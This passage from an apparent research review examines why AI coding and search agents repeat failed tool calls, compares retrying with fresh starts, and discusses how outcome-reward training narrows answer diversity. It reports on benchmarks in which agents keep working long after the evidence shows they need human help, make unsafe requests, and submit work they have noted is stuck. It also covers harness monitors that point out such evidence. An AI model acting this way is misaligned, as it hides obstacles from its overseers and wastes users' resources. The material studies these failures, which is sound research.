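**Describing the failure.** The harness replaces the failed call with a short note, for example that `find_contact` failed because of an unrecognised argument name. In the probability test with all six models, this reduced the average increase from 17.4 nats to 4.1. In two models, a bare note that attempt 1 failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the diagnosis. In the 24 tasks, exact repeats fell from 31% to 16%, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

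To ban the string of a failed call, the software blocks the last token that would complete it. It leaves the first token available because a corrected call often begins the same way. Exact repeats fell to 8%, but the number of solved tasks did not change.

Banning an exact string does not stop an agent from repeating the strategy behind it. In one task, the agent converted 88 kilometres to miles and then had to save the result. It called `write_file` with the content `str(54.6806)`, which the tool could not parse, and under the standard harness it repeated the call until it ran out of steps. With the ban, it made no exact repeats, but it added pieces of the error message as an extra argument and never corrected the faulty content. Such a ban would also allow the billing agent's two rounding edits.

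**Telling the model not to repeat.** The instruction "Do not repeat a call that has already failed" did not clearly reduce repetition in the tasks, and in the probability test it changed the log-probability of a repeat by only 0.07 nats. It seems more likely to have had little influence than to have backfired. Gumaan connects the result with research on negative instructions, which has found that naming something in a prompt can make a model more likely to produce it even when the prompt forbids it. That explanation fits poorly here because the instruction does not name the call.

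The agent nevertheless solved 14 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it, for reasons Gumaan could not identify. By contrast, Ye's instruction to switch tools after a failure sharply changed how GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose tools. Those models are more capable and had a list of other tools to switch to.

Deleting the failed call produced by far the most repetition, even though it removed the text that the model could copy.

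### Why deletion can bring the same call back

Deleting the record of a failed call returns the context to what it was before the attempt, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. Arimbur's retry procedure can get stuck in the same way. In the kilometre task, one successful step was followed by five identical failures. Four of the five failed calls repeated an earlier one, and this 80% rate is the same as the average over all tasks.

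Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that the change must be something other than the failed call itself. A description of the failure meets both conditions but does not guarantee a new approach, because the task and the tool list that led to the call remain in the context. In the kilometre task, the agent also repeated its call five times when given a description of the failure.

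The deletion result also limits the main finding. Keeping the record led to far fewer exact repeats than deleting it (31% against 80%), so the record helped this agent move away from its own failed calls. In the probability test, the record made failed calls more likely, but that test used supplied calls. None of them was the model's first choice beforehand, so exact repeats could only increase. A call the agent has just chosen under greedy decoding is already its first choice, and any change to the context may displace it. Gumaan did not measure corrective gain for the models' own mistakes, which are the ones an agent has to recover from.

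### Two arguments for a fresh start

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, recommend clearing the history after a few failed repairs. They model how the benefit of each further attempt declines:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t the number of repair attempts and λ the rate of decline. The time until a model loses θ percent of its effectiveness is ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so an 80% loss takes ln(5)/1.11, or about 1.4 attempts. They round this up to two.

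The problems left for later attempts are likely to be harder, as in the repair tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, so a declining curve does not show that the history does harm. The comparison with fresh starts is better evidence. Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. In one condition, the models kept repairing their programs. In the others, they started again from the original problem once their effectiveness had fallen by 50% or 80%.

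With a fresh start at the 50% point, Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.3% of the problems instead of 72.6%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B solved 92.1% instead of 84.1%. The average gain across the nine models was about 4 percentage points. Two models solved one problem fewer with the earlier restart, but all nine gained from the later one.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes the case with a probability model. The first attempt at a task succeeds with probability p₀. If it fails, the failed attempt stays in the context and lowers the chance of success to p₁ for every later attempt. The chance of success within K attempts is then

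P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang applied this to a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If the attempts were independent, three would solve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Setting p₁ to 0.113 gives the actual 81.2%, since 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812. On this account, clearing the context before each retry would solve about 21% more tasks.

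This calculation is weak evidence that a fresh start helps. The model assumes that old attempts lower the chance of success and that clearing them restores it, so a fresh start always does better in it. Yang also chose p₁ to match a single figure, so the close fit doesn't test the model.

Differences in task difficulty can produce the same gap. If an agent always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate stays at 75% however often it retries, but the formula for independent attempts predicts 98% after three attempts. In Yang's own data, an agent called USEagent solved 49.5% of its tasks in five fresh, independent attempts, although the formula predicts 86.7%.

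Task difficulty also has a strong effect in the much larger collection of 147,002 coding-agent runs that *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed. Outcomes of different attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82, so an agent that failed a task once usually failed it again.

### What reconciles the results

Random sampling explains most of the conflict between Gumaan's deletion result and the gains that Adnan and Kuhn report. The billing model from the first section gives a rounding edit a probability of 0.60, opening the settings file 0.30 and asking the user 0.10. With greedy decoding, it chooses the rounding edit after every deletion. If the software samples from these probabilities instead, the chance of choosing that edit three times in a row is 0.6³, or about 22%.

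The sampling temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable option. At a temperature of 0.2, the software raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. The chance of rounding becomes 0.6⁵/(0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0.1⁵), or about 97%, so a fresh start at a low temperature is almost as repetitive as one with greedy decoding.

Adnan and Kuhn do not state their temperature, but their results imply some randomness. With greedy decoding, a model restarted from the same prompt would write the same first program, which had already failed.

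In the robot-programming experiment in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, a model with 7 billion parameters recovered from 68.3% of 252 failures within five retries by writing new programs without seeing its failed one or receiving feedback. The retries could differ because the temperature was 0.7; greedy decoding would have produced the same program each time. Adding short guidance to the prompt raised recovery to 85.3%. Guidance based on a different failure worked just as well (86.1%), so the model benefited from general advice about the task, not from a diagnosis of its own mistake.

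Under greedy decoding, a model of any size returns the same output for the same input, so model size cannot explain why deletion failed in Gumaan's tasks. Size could still affect the harm from leaving a failed attempt in the context, and thus how much a fresh start can help.

The choice of outcome affects how to read the results but explains little of the conflict between them. Adnan and Kuhn and Yang count solved problems, not repeated actions, and an agent may repeat itself often and still solve more problems. But deletion did not improve task success in Gumaan's experiment either, where the agent solved 8 tasks with deletion and 10 without it.

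A fresh start also discards useful work, which matters little for a short Python function but a great deal in a large repository. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting agents under a fixed token budget. Continuing solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting in 216 of the 224 settings they compared. In one typical setting, agents solved 46% of tasks when they continued and 42% when they restarted. These restarts came early in a run, before any confirmed failure, so restarting may still help after several failed repairs.

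An agent can also clear its conversation but keep its work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that restarted agents with the code edits from the abandoned run. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with the edits, but only to 66.8% without them.

### Tests on larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated Gumaan's measurement on a model above 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, G per token weakened from −1.21 in the smallest model to −0.71 in the largest. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore rejects the extrapolation as a prediction.

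Copying also affects larger models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro coding problems that each model had previously failed. When the conversation contained five earlier turns with a wrong solution, accuracy fell by an average of 36%. The models received no message that the solutions were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback would have counteracted the effect.

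In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a failed solution to a problem and asked for a new one. Accuracy fell even when the prompt labelled the solution as incorrect and warned against copying it. In a number puzzle, the new answers were also closer in structure to the failed solution than answers written without it. The models were therefore reusing part of the failed approach, which a ban on repeating exact strings would not catch.

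The strongest models lost much less accuracy in the version of the test that asked them to check the failed solution themselves. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a failed solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 66% to 44%, while GPT-5's stayed at about 88%. On another set, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 82%.

Reasoning before answering may protect a model better than size alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that even large models without reasoning became less accurate as more of their own errors appeared in their history. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the protection is incomplete, as Qwen3-32B still fell from 65% to 41% in the mathematics test by Cheng and colleagues.

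The most recent evidence comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents that covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. After submitting faulty code, an agent received the next request either in the same conversation or in a fresh one with the same code. In the three models compared this way, the fresh conversation changed the failure rate on the next request by +4.1, +0.4 and −1.2 percentage points. Only the 4.1-point increase was statistically clear. The agents did not know that their earlier work had failed, so the comparison tests whether an old conversation does harm, not how a model responds to a recorded failure.

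## Agents that keep working after the evidence says they need help

Changing strategy does not help a coding agent when the fault is outside its control. If only an administrator can make the source files writable, the agent cannot save a fix, however well it understands the bug. It should stop and ask for help. An agent that continues after the evidence shows that it cannot succeed alone is over-persisting. The opposite error is a premature handoff, in which the agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried a reasonable way to recover.

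*Knowing When to Stop* measures both errors with the ImpasseBench benchmark. The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and injected faults into the environment. Eight models produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. The step limit was generous, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within it.

### Faults that call for different responses

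The benchmark has twelve faults of four types:

| Type | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier (six faults) | The agent may not write to the source files | Check the permitted ways to recover, then report what help is needed |
| Verification limit (three) | The agent cannot read the test files | Save the repair and report that it is unverified |
| Temporary fault (two) | The sandbox that runs commands refuses two calls, then recovers | Retry and continue |
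| Task mismatch (one) | The reported bug is already absent | Check the behaviour and report the mismatch |

If every barrier were persistent, an agent could score well by giving up at the first error. The temporary faults make that a mistake, because a retry would have worked.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks for the same purpose. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

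### When the evidence is sufficient

The researchers call the step at which an agent has enough evidence t\*. For each fault, they wrote a card that the agent never sees, and a program compares every tool call and its output with this card. The evidence is sufficient at the first step by which the log contains:

- the expected failure, as many times in a row as the card requires;
- an observation that identifies the cause;
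- for a missing software package, a failed attempt to install or download it.

If the source files belong to root, the administrator account, the expected failure is a refused edit. Either the owner's name or a refused attempt to change the files' permissions identifies the cause. If the agent loses its sandbox, the card requires three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

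These thresholds are conventions. Three connection errors do not prove that a fourth call will fail, so a few more retries would be reasonable, though sixty would not. The missing package is also a doubtful example of a persistent barrier, because an agent can sometimes write the right code without being able to test it. In a later experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent produced a correct repair in at least 46 of 100 runs with this fault, without asking for help in any of them. This fault accounts for only 6% of the runs with persistent barriers, so it has little effect on the totals.

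### The share of remaining steps used

Over-persistence can be expressed as the share of the remaining budget that an agent uses after t\*:

S = N_post / (B − t\*),

where N_post is the number of valid tool calls after t\* and B is the budget of 80 steps. An agent that stops at t\* has an S of 0, and one that makes a tool call at every remaining step has an S of 1.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in the library sqlparse, whose source files were owned by root. According to the paper's case records, the agent had sufficient evidence that it needed help at step 13 (t\*). It made 67 more calls before its 80-step budget ran out, including further attempts to write to the files and edits to a throwaway copy. S is therefore 67/(80 − 13), or 1. The paper's opening figure instead places t\* at step 5, which would make S at least 67/75, or 0.89.

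In a second run of the same task, the agent also had a tool for asking a human for help. At step 12 it had sufficient evidence that it needed help, but it made 30 more calls before using the tool at step 43. S for this run is 30/(80 − 12), or 0.44.

S counts every call, whether or not it is useful. An agent that uses ten calls to write a correct repair while a package is missing gets the same S as one that tries ten times to install the package.

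### How often agents over-persist

When agents had no tool for asking a human, they gathered sufficient evidence that they needed help in 98.6% of the 4,344 runs with a persistent barrier, on average within eight steps. They still used up the whole budget in 33.5% of the runs, and all of those runs contained sufficient evidence. The mean S was 0.54.

The models differed greatly:

| Model | Tasks solved without a fault | Runs that used up the budget | Mean calls after t\* |
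|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 11.1 |

The two strongest models and the two weakest nearly always stopped before the limit, while the four in between often did not, so skill at repair does not explain these differences.

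All the agents could stop honestly by calling `task_complete` and stating that they had not verified the repair. But calling that tool normally means that the agent considers the task finished, so it is awkward for an agent with no repair to submit. Some of the over-persistence may come from the tools the agents were given.

### Over-persistence without perseveration

An agent can over-persist by repeating one failed action or by trying many different actions that are all hopeless. For one fault, the early loss of the sandbox, the paper separates exact repeats from new requests. It counts a call as a repeat if the agent had already made it with the same arguments after t\*.

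After losing the sandbox, Kimi K2.5 made an average of 70.6 more calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74.0. Exact repeats made up 79.3% of Kimi's calls and 5.9% of Haiku's, so Kimi made about 15 different requests per run and Haiku about 70. Both persisted far too long, but counting exact repeats would identify only Kimi.

Haiku's 70 requests may represent fewer than 70 strategies. An agent may list a folder, print the date and open a file all to check whether the sandbox has returned. The paper does not classify strategies, so Haiku may have perseverated by repeating a strategy through different requests.

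An agent over-persists when it keeps working after the evidence shows that it cannot succeed without help, whether or not it changes its strategy. The billing agent that keeps rounding the same number perseverates but does not over-persist, because it could open the settings file and correct the tax rate itself. If that file were locked and the agent tried ten unrelated ways to edit it after learning that only an administrator could unlock it, the agent would over-persist without perseverating. A budget exhaustion rate of 33.5% therefore does not measure how often agents perseverate.

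### Recognising a failure without acting on it

The program sets t\* by checking what the log contains, so an agent might continue past t\* because it has not understood the evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with agents that answer questions using a search tool. In some runs, the tool returned only paragraphs about other subjects. After each search, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that the question would not affect the run.

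Models judged the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But even after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to give an answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on only one of 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, so it often kept searching when it could already have answered correctly.

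The three smallest models recognised the failure, but each further useless result slightly lowered their chance of stopping, by 1 to 2 percentage points. Most of the models tested were small and their task was not coding, so this explanation may not hold for every agent in ImpasseBench.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed necessary information from software and database tasks and gave agents a tool to ask for it. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

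### A tool for asking a human

ImpasseBench also ran the tasks with an extra tool, `escalate_to_human`, and told agents to use it for persistent problems they could not solve. Calling the tool ends the run and files a report on the fault, the attempted fixes and the help needed.

In the 4,271 pairs of runs where the agent had sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. The average t\*, the step at which the evidence became sufficient, stayed at 7.5, so the agents found the evidence no sooner but acted on it more often. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. Requests that the researchers class as unsafe occurred in 3.8% of runs without the tool, always after t\*, and in under 1% of runs with it.

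The benefit depended on the model. Haiku's rate of budget exhaustion fell from 90.4% to 25.8% and Kimi's from 87.1% to 13.8%. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of runs, and its behaviour after t\* hardly changed.

After early sandbox loss, Haiku's calls fell from 74.0 to 3.0, but Kimi still made 44.8, and 82% of them were exact repeats. A tendency to repeat doesn't seem to explain why Kimi responded less to the tool, because Gemini 3.5 Flash had repeated itself almost as often and its calls fell from 36.6 to 3.0.

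The tool also led to ten premature handoffs, the escalations after a temporary editor fault mentioned in the first section. They were the only escalations in 816 runs with a temporary sandbox failure, and none came with a repair. GPT-5.6 Terra made nine of them, and its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though the drop did not meet the paper's threshold for significance. Ten is small compared with the 1,168 fewer exhausted budgets, but the benchmark has far more runs with persistent barriers than with temporary faults. The balance could be different where most faults clear by themselves.

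In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of tasks where the reported bug had already been fixed. Telling them to reproduce the bug first reduced these changes, but it also led them to leave some partly fixed bugs alone.

Agents may also ask poor questions. Trinh and colleagues score questions by precision, the share that are relevant, and recall, the share of information gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Their Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 0.263 and a recall of 0.346, for an Ask-F1 of 0.30. It solved 9.4% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 69.1% when it had all the information from the start.

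The requests for help in ImpasseBench were usually clearer about the fault than about the agent's own work. A language model judged 74.1% of them sufficient for a person to act on. Most of the others left out part of what the agent had finished, had tested or still had to do.

### A monitor that points out the evidence

Because Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the tool, the researchers added a monitor to its harness. The monitor looks for related problems, such as a refused edit, root ownership and a refused permission change for the same file. It then shows these to the agent again with a partly completed request for help, but the agent still decides whether to continue.

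The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the fault and the agent continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, agents asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3% without it, and finished with a correct repair in 21.8%, up from 7.6%. No run succeeded before the script removed the fault, so the gain depends on someone responding to the request.

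Most of the gain came from faults that are easy to recognize. When the agent could not write to the source files, successful repairs rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. After sandbox loss, they fell from 32 to 26. The monitor sends no reminder for connection errors because it cannot distinguish a lasting outage from a temporary one.

This experiment provides little evidence about over-persistence, since Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used up its budget even without the monitor. Its usual error was to end the run with an unverified result when it could have asked for help.

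Agents succeeded on 50.3% of fault-free tasks without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor sent no reminders in these runs, so it cannot have caused the difference, but the sample was too small to meet the researchers' criterion for ruling out harm.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter method with their search agents. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. This raised every model's success when the tool was failing. Writing the same rule into the prompt worked only partly or not at all. When the prompt instead stated the action budget, the smaller models waited until their last action to answer, even when the budget was doubled from eight actions to sixteen.

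Deciding when to stop an ordinary coding run, with no injected fault, is much harder. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict failure from an agent's last three actions and their results. On runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, their monitor let 99.0% of successful runs continue but stopped only 5.0% of failing ones. Claude Opus 5, monitoring runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 32.3% of failures, but it also stopped 4.3% of successful runs and raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

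Srinivasan and colleagues found that early warning signs mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. When they compared successful and failed attempts at the same task after 20,000 tokens, their monitors rated the failed attempt as riskier only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

### Whether training for completion is the cause

*Knowing When to Stop* attributes over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. The researchers infer this cause but did not test it. They used already trained models and varied only the tools, instructions and harness.

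The inference is plausible because an agent rewarded only for passing tests earns no more by correctly reporting a blocked task than by working until its budget runs out. Training on impossible tasks doesn't automatically change this. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks that required them to retry, switch tools or stop, but gave no reward for stopping correctly, to avoid encouraging them to stop too early.

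However, training for completion does not explain why budget exhaustion ranged from 0% to 90% across the eight models, since their developers presumably trained all of them to complete tasks. The paper also uses a bias towards completion to explain why the Qwen models end a run without asking for help, so the same cause would have to produce both long persistence and early endings.

A test would compare the same model before and after training with outcome rewards, using the same harness, faults and budget. If the training causes over-persistence, S should rise under persistent barriers. The test should also include temporary faults, because more persistence could help there. Training a second copy of the model for equally long on the same tasks, but also rewarding correct handoffs, would show whether the over-persistence comes from the lack of a reward for stopping.

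Testing only a trained agent can't show whether training caused it to persist. Zhang and colleagues found that a search agent trained by reinforcement learning largely failed to stop when the evidence warranted it, but so did most of the other agents. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared successive versions of one model and found that training with verifiable rewards made it less likely to decline unanswerable questions, though the test used single answers without tools. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) also tested the same small models before and after training, in a puzzle world where a familiar tool sometimes stops working.

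## Training on single answers and the repeated wrong answer

The strongest evidence that outcome rewards increase repetition comes from mathematics. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards one answer per problem. They let the models try each problem several times, and after a wrong answer they told the model only that the answer was wrong and to try again.

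### Fewer new answers after training

Liu and colleagues count effective answers, meaning answers the model has not given in an earlier turn. A model that answers 2, 0, 2, 1 and 0 gives three effective answers in five turns. In their main experiment, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single answers and then gave it five turns per problem. On about 70% of the problems it failed in all five turns, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

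They report no matching figure from before training. Counting only failed problems also raises the percentage, because a model that varies its answers is more likely to find the right one, and solved problems aren't counted. Their comparison of published models with the models they were trained from is a better test of the effect of training. The table gives effective answers as a share of all answers.

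| Training algorithm | Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

The share fell for every model in the comparison, but by very different amounts. The models differed in size and training data, so the table does not show which algorithm does the most harm. Most of the "before" models came straight from pretraining, and they may vary their answers because they handle conversation poorly rather than because they use the feedback. The ratios are also hard to compare with the 70% figure. Five identical answers would give a ratio of 20%, so the 15.4% must come from longer conversations or a different way of counting.

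In one puzzle, letters take their values from a repeating pattern of eight numbers, one of them unknown, and the letters of "numeric" must add up to −1. Before training, the model's five answers were 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. After single-turn training, it answered 2 all five times, with nearly the same working each time.

The correct answer is 1, because the other six letters add up to −2. By changing its answer, the untrained model solved the problem on its fourth attempt, but the checker rejected the answer, perhaps because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of "1".

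### How reward concentrates the answers

Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to the way outcome rewards concentrate probability on a few answers. They describe this concentration with two quantities, where q(y) is the probability of answer y:

- entropy: H = −Σ q(y) ln q(y);
- collision probability: Coll = Σ q(y)².

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across answers, and is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers match. Both answers are y with probability q(y)², so the collision probability is the sum of q(y)² over all possible answers.

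If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, two independent draws match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The entropy is 0.325 nats.

The two quantities are linked by the bound

Coll ≥ exp(−H).

The bound holds because Coll is the average of q(y) over answers drawn from the model, −H is the average of ln q(y) over the same answers, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. So ln Coll ≥ −H, and the minimum rate of repetition rises as entropy falls. In the example, the minimum match rate is exp(−0.325), or 72%, and the actual rate is 82%. If the two answers were equally likely, the minimum and actual rates would both be 50%.

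### The gap in the argument

The bound depends on the assumption that the model draws every answer from the same probabilities, as if it had never seen the feedback. Liu and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, arguing that single-turn training does not guarantee that a model can work over several turns. The bound therefore gives the repetition rate of a model that ignores feedback, but does not show that training makes a model ignore it.

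Training can increase repetition even if the model's response to feedback stays the same. Suppose "try again" always divides the odds of repeating an answer by four. Before training, the model gives its favourite wrong answer with probability 0.5, so the odds are 1 to 1. Feedback lowers them to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. After training, the probability is 0.9 and the odds are 9 to 1. The same feedback lowers them to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. To tell whether training weakened the response to feedback, researchers would have to compare the odds before and after the message. Gumaan's corrective gain would be misleading here because it falls from 0.92 to 0.26 even though the effect on the odds is the same.

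Concentrated probabilities may also not be enough to explain the 70% figure. A model unaffected by feedback would need to give its most likely wrong answer with a probability of about 0.93 to repeat it five times in a row in 70% of cases. In eight independent draws, such a model would produce fewer than 1.6 different answers on average. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the answers of a model trained with GRPO on problems it had not yet solved, and found an average of 4.8 different answers in eight draws. They used other models and problems, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a second cause, such as the copying of earlier text that Gumaan measured, which cannot affect independent draws.

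*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether single-turn training makes a model worse at using feedback. After each wrong answer, a teacher model that knew the solution gave hints without revealing it. With these hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 31.93% across abstract puzzles, competitive programming and linguistics. After additional single-turn training on mathematics, it averaged 31.86%. Training over several turns with a teacher raised the average to 38.86%.

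In this experiment, single-turn training neither helped nor hurt. But the scores count solved problems, not repeated answers. Google had also presumably trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on outcome rewards before the experiment, so any harm could already have happened. The model did repeat itself. On one differential equation, the teacher identified the faulty assumption, but the model wrote that it should stick with its answer. After a second, more precise hint, it gave the same answer again without any reasoning.

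### From rewarded answers to wrong ones

It is not obvious why rewarding correct answers would make a model repeat wrong ones. GRPO trains a model on the differences in reward between several answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the problem has no direct effect on the weights.

Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. A model in training produced fewer different answers than the untrained model did in the same number of attempts, even on problems it had never solved. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports a similar effect from 256 responses per question. Reinforcement learning lowered the entropy of the final answers at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the untrained model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained model often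 concentrated on a wrong answer. Concentrating on a wrong answer is closer to perseveration than losing variety among correct answers is, although nobody told these models that they had failed.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entropy of final answers from the model DAPO-32B fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Assuming natural logarithms, the bound above implies that the minimum chance of two answers matching rose from 20% to 54%. Accuracy also rose, from 43.0% to 61.3%, so many of the additional matches must be correct answers, which do no harm when repeated.

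At the same time, the average entropy of the model's next token rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so its wording became less predictable even as its conclusions became more predictable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) also reports that the most uncertain tokens tended to become more uncertain during training. A measure based on wording could therefore miss a growing tendency to reach the same answer. A fall in entropy is also ambiguous because it can mean that training removed errors, redundant phrasing or useful solutions, according to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026).

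### Variety among correct solutions

Training can also reduce the number of ways a model solves a problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with several correct solutions and a program to tell them apart. They measured diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn correct answers use different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. The number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

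They explain this as a winner-takes-all process. All correct solutions earn the same reward, but the model samples some more often than others. The frequent solutions receive more reinforcement, which makes them even more frequent. A rare solution eventually stops appearing in the samples and so receives no reinforcement.

Recent large models also tend strongly to give the same answer when they attempt a problem repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured a set of graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. This repetition is not perseveration, because the answers were correct and did not need to change.

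On ordinary programming problems, the loss of diversity is smaller. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) used JPlag to measure how similar programs were. JPlag is a plagiarism detector that recognises copied code even when someone has renamed the variables. Each of the 2,745 comparisons was between a trained and an untrained model on one problem. Training on correctness alone made the programs more alike in 57.2% of comparisons and less alike in 36.1%. The average change in diversity was only −0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

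The form of the outcome reward can also affect diversity. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained models with a group reward that credits a program only if it is the only one in its group to succeed, so a second copy of a working program earns nothing. This reward increased diversity in 66.9% of comparisons, although it too depends only on whether programs pass their tests.

Outcome rewards commonly reduce diversity, but the loss is not inevitable, because it also depends on other parts of the training recipe. Many algorithms include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual form of this penalty does not prevent the loss, and proposes other forms that preserve diversity. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss to continued training on problems the model can already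 solve. In that account, the later stages of training add little accuracy and cause most of the loss.

All these studies compare independent answers, which may reveal little about how a model responds to a failure. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gained from four additional independent attempts and from four attempts with feedback. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08. Models with more varied answers were thus no more likely to make good use of feedback.

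### Training with "try again"

Liu and colleagues propose training models on the situation in which they fail. Their method, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), turns an ordinary problem set into conversations. The model answers a problem, and if the answer is wrong, the next prompt contains the problem, all the model's earlier answers and a message such as "try again". The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or reaches a limit, usually five turns.

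A correct answer in turn t earns γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and t starts at 0. With γ = 0.5, success is worth 1 in the first turn, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third. The method then subtracts a penalty for repeated answers:

R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T).

Here E is the number of effective answers, T is the number of turns and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the model never succeeds, the first term is 0. The table applies the formula to a problem whose correct answer is 1, with λ set to 0.5 for illustration.

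| Answers given | Reward for success alone | Reward with decay and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2, 0, −1, 3, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | −0.40 |

A reward for success alone gives five identical failures the same score as five different ones. Adding a penalty for repeated answers lowers the score of the identical failures, so training favors varied answers even on problems the model never solves.

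### What the gains show

Liu and colleagues report that UFO raised success within five turns by up to 14% compared with single-turn training, a figure taken from the training curves. In the final results on the mathematics problems used for training, the gain was 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points across five models. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, success rose from 79.7% to 88.5%.

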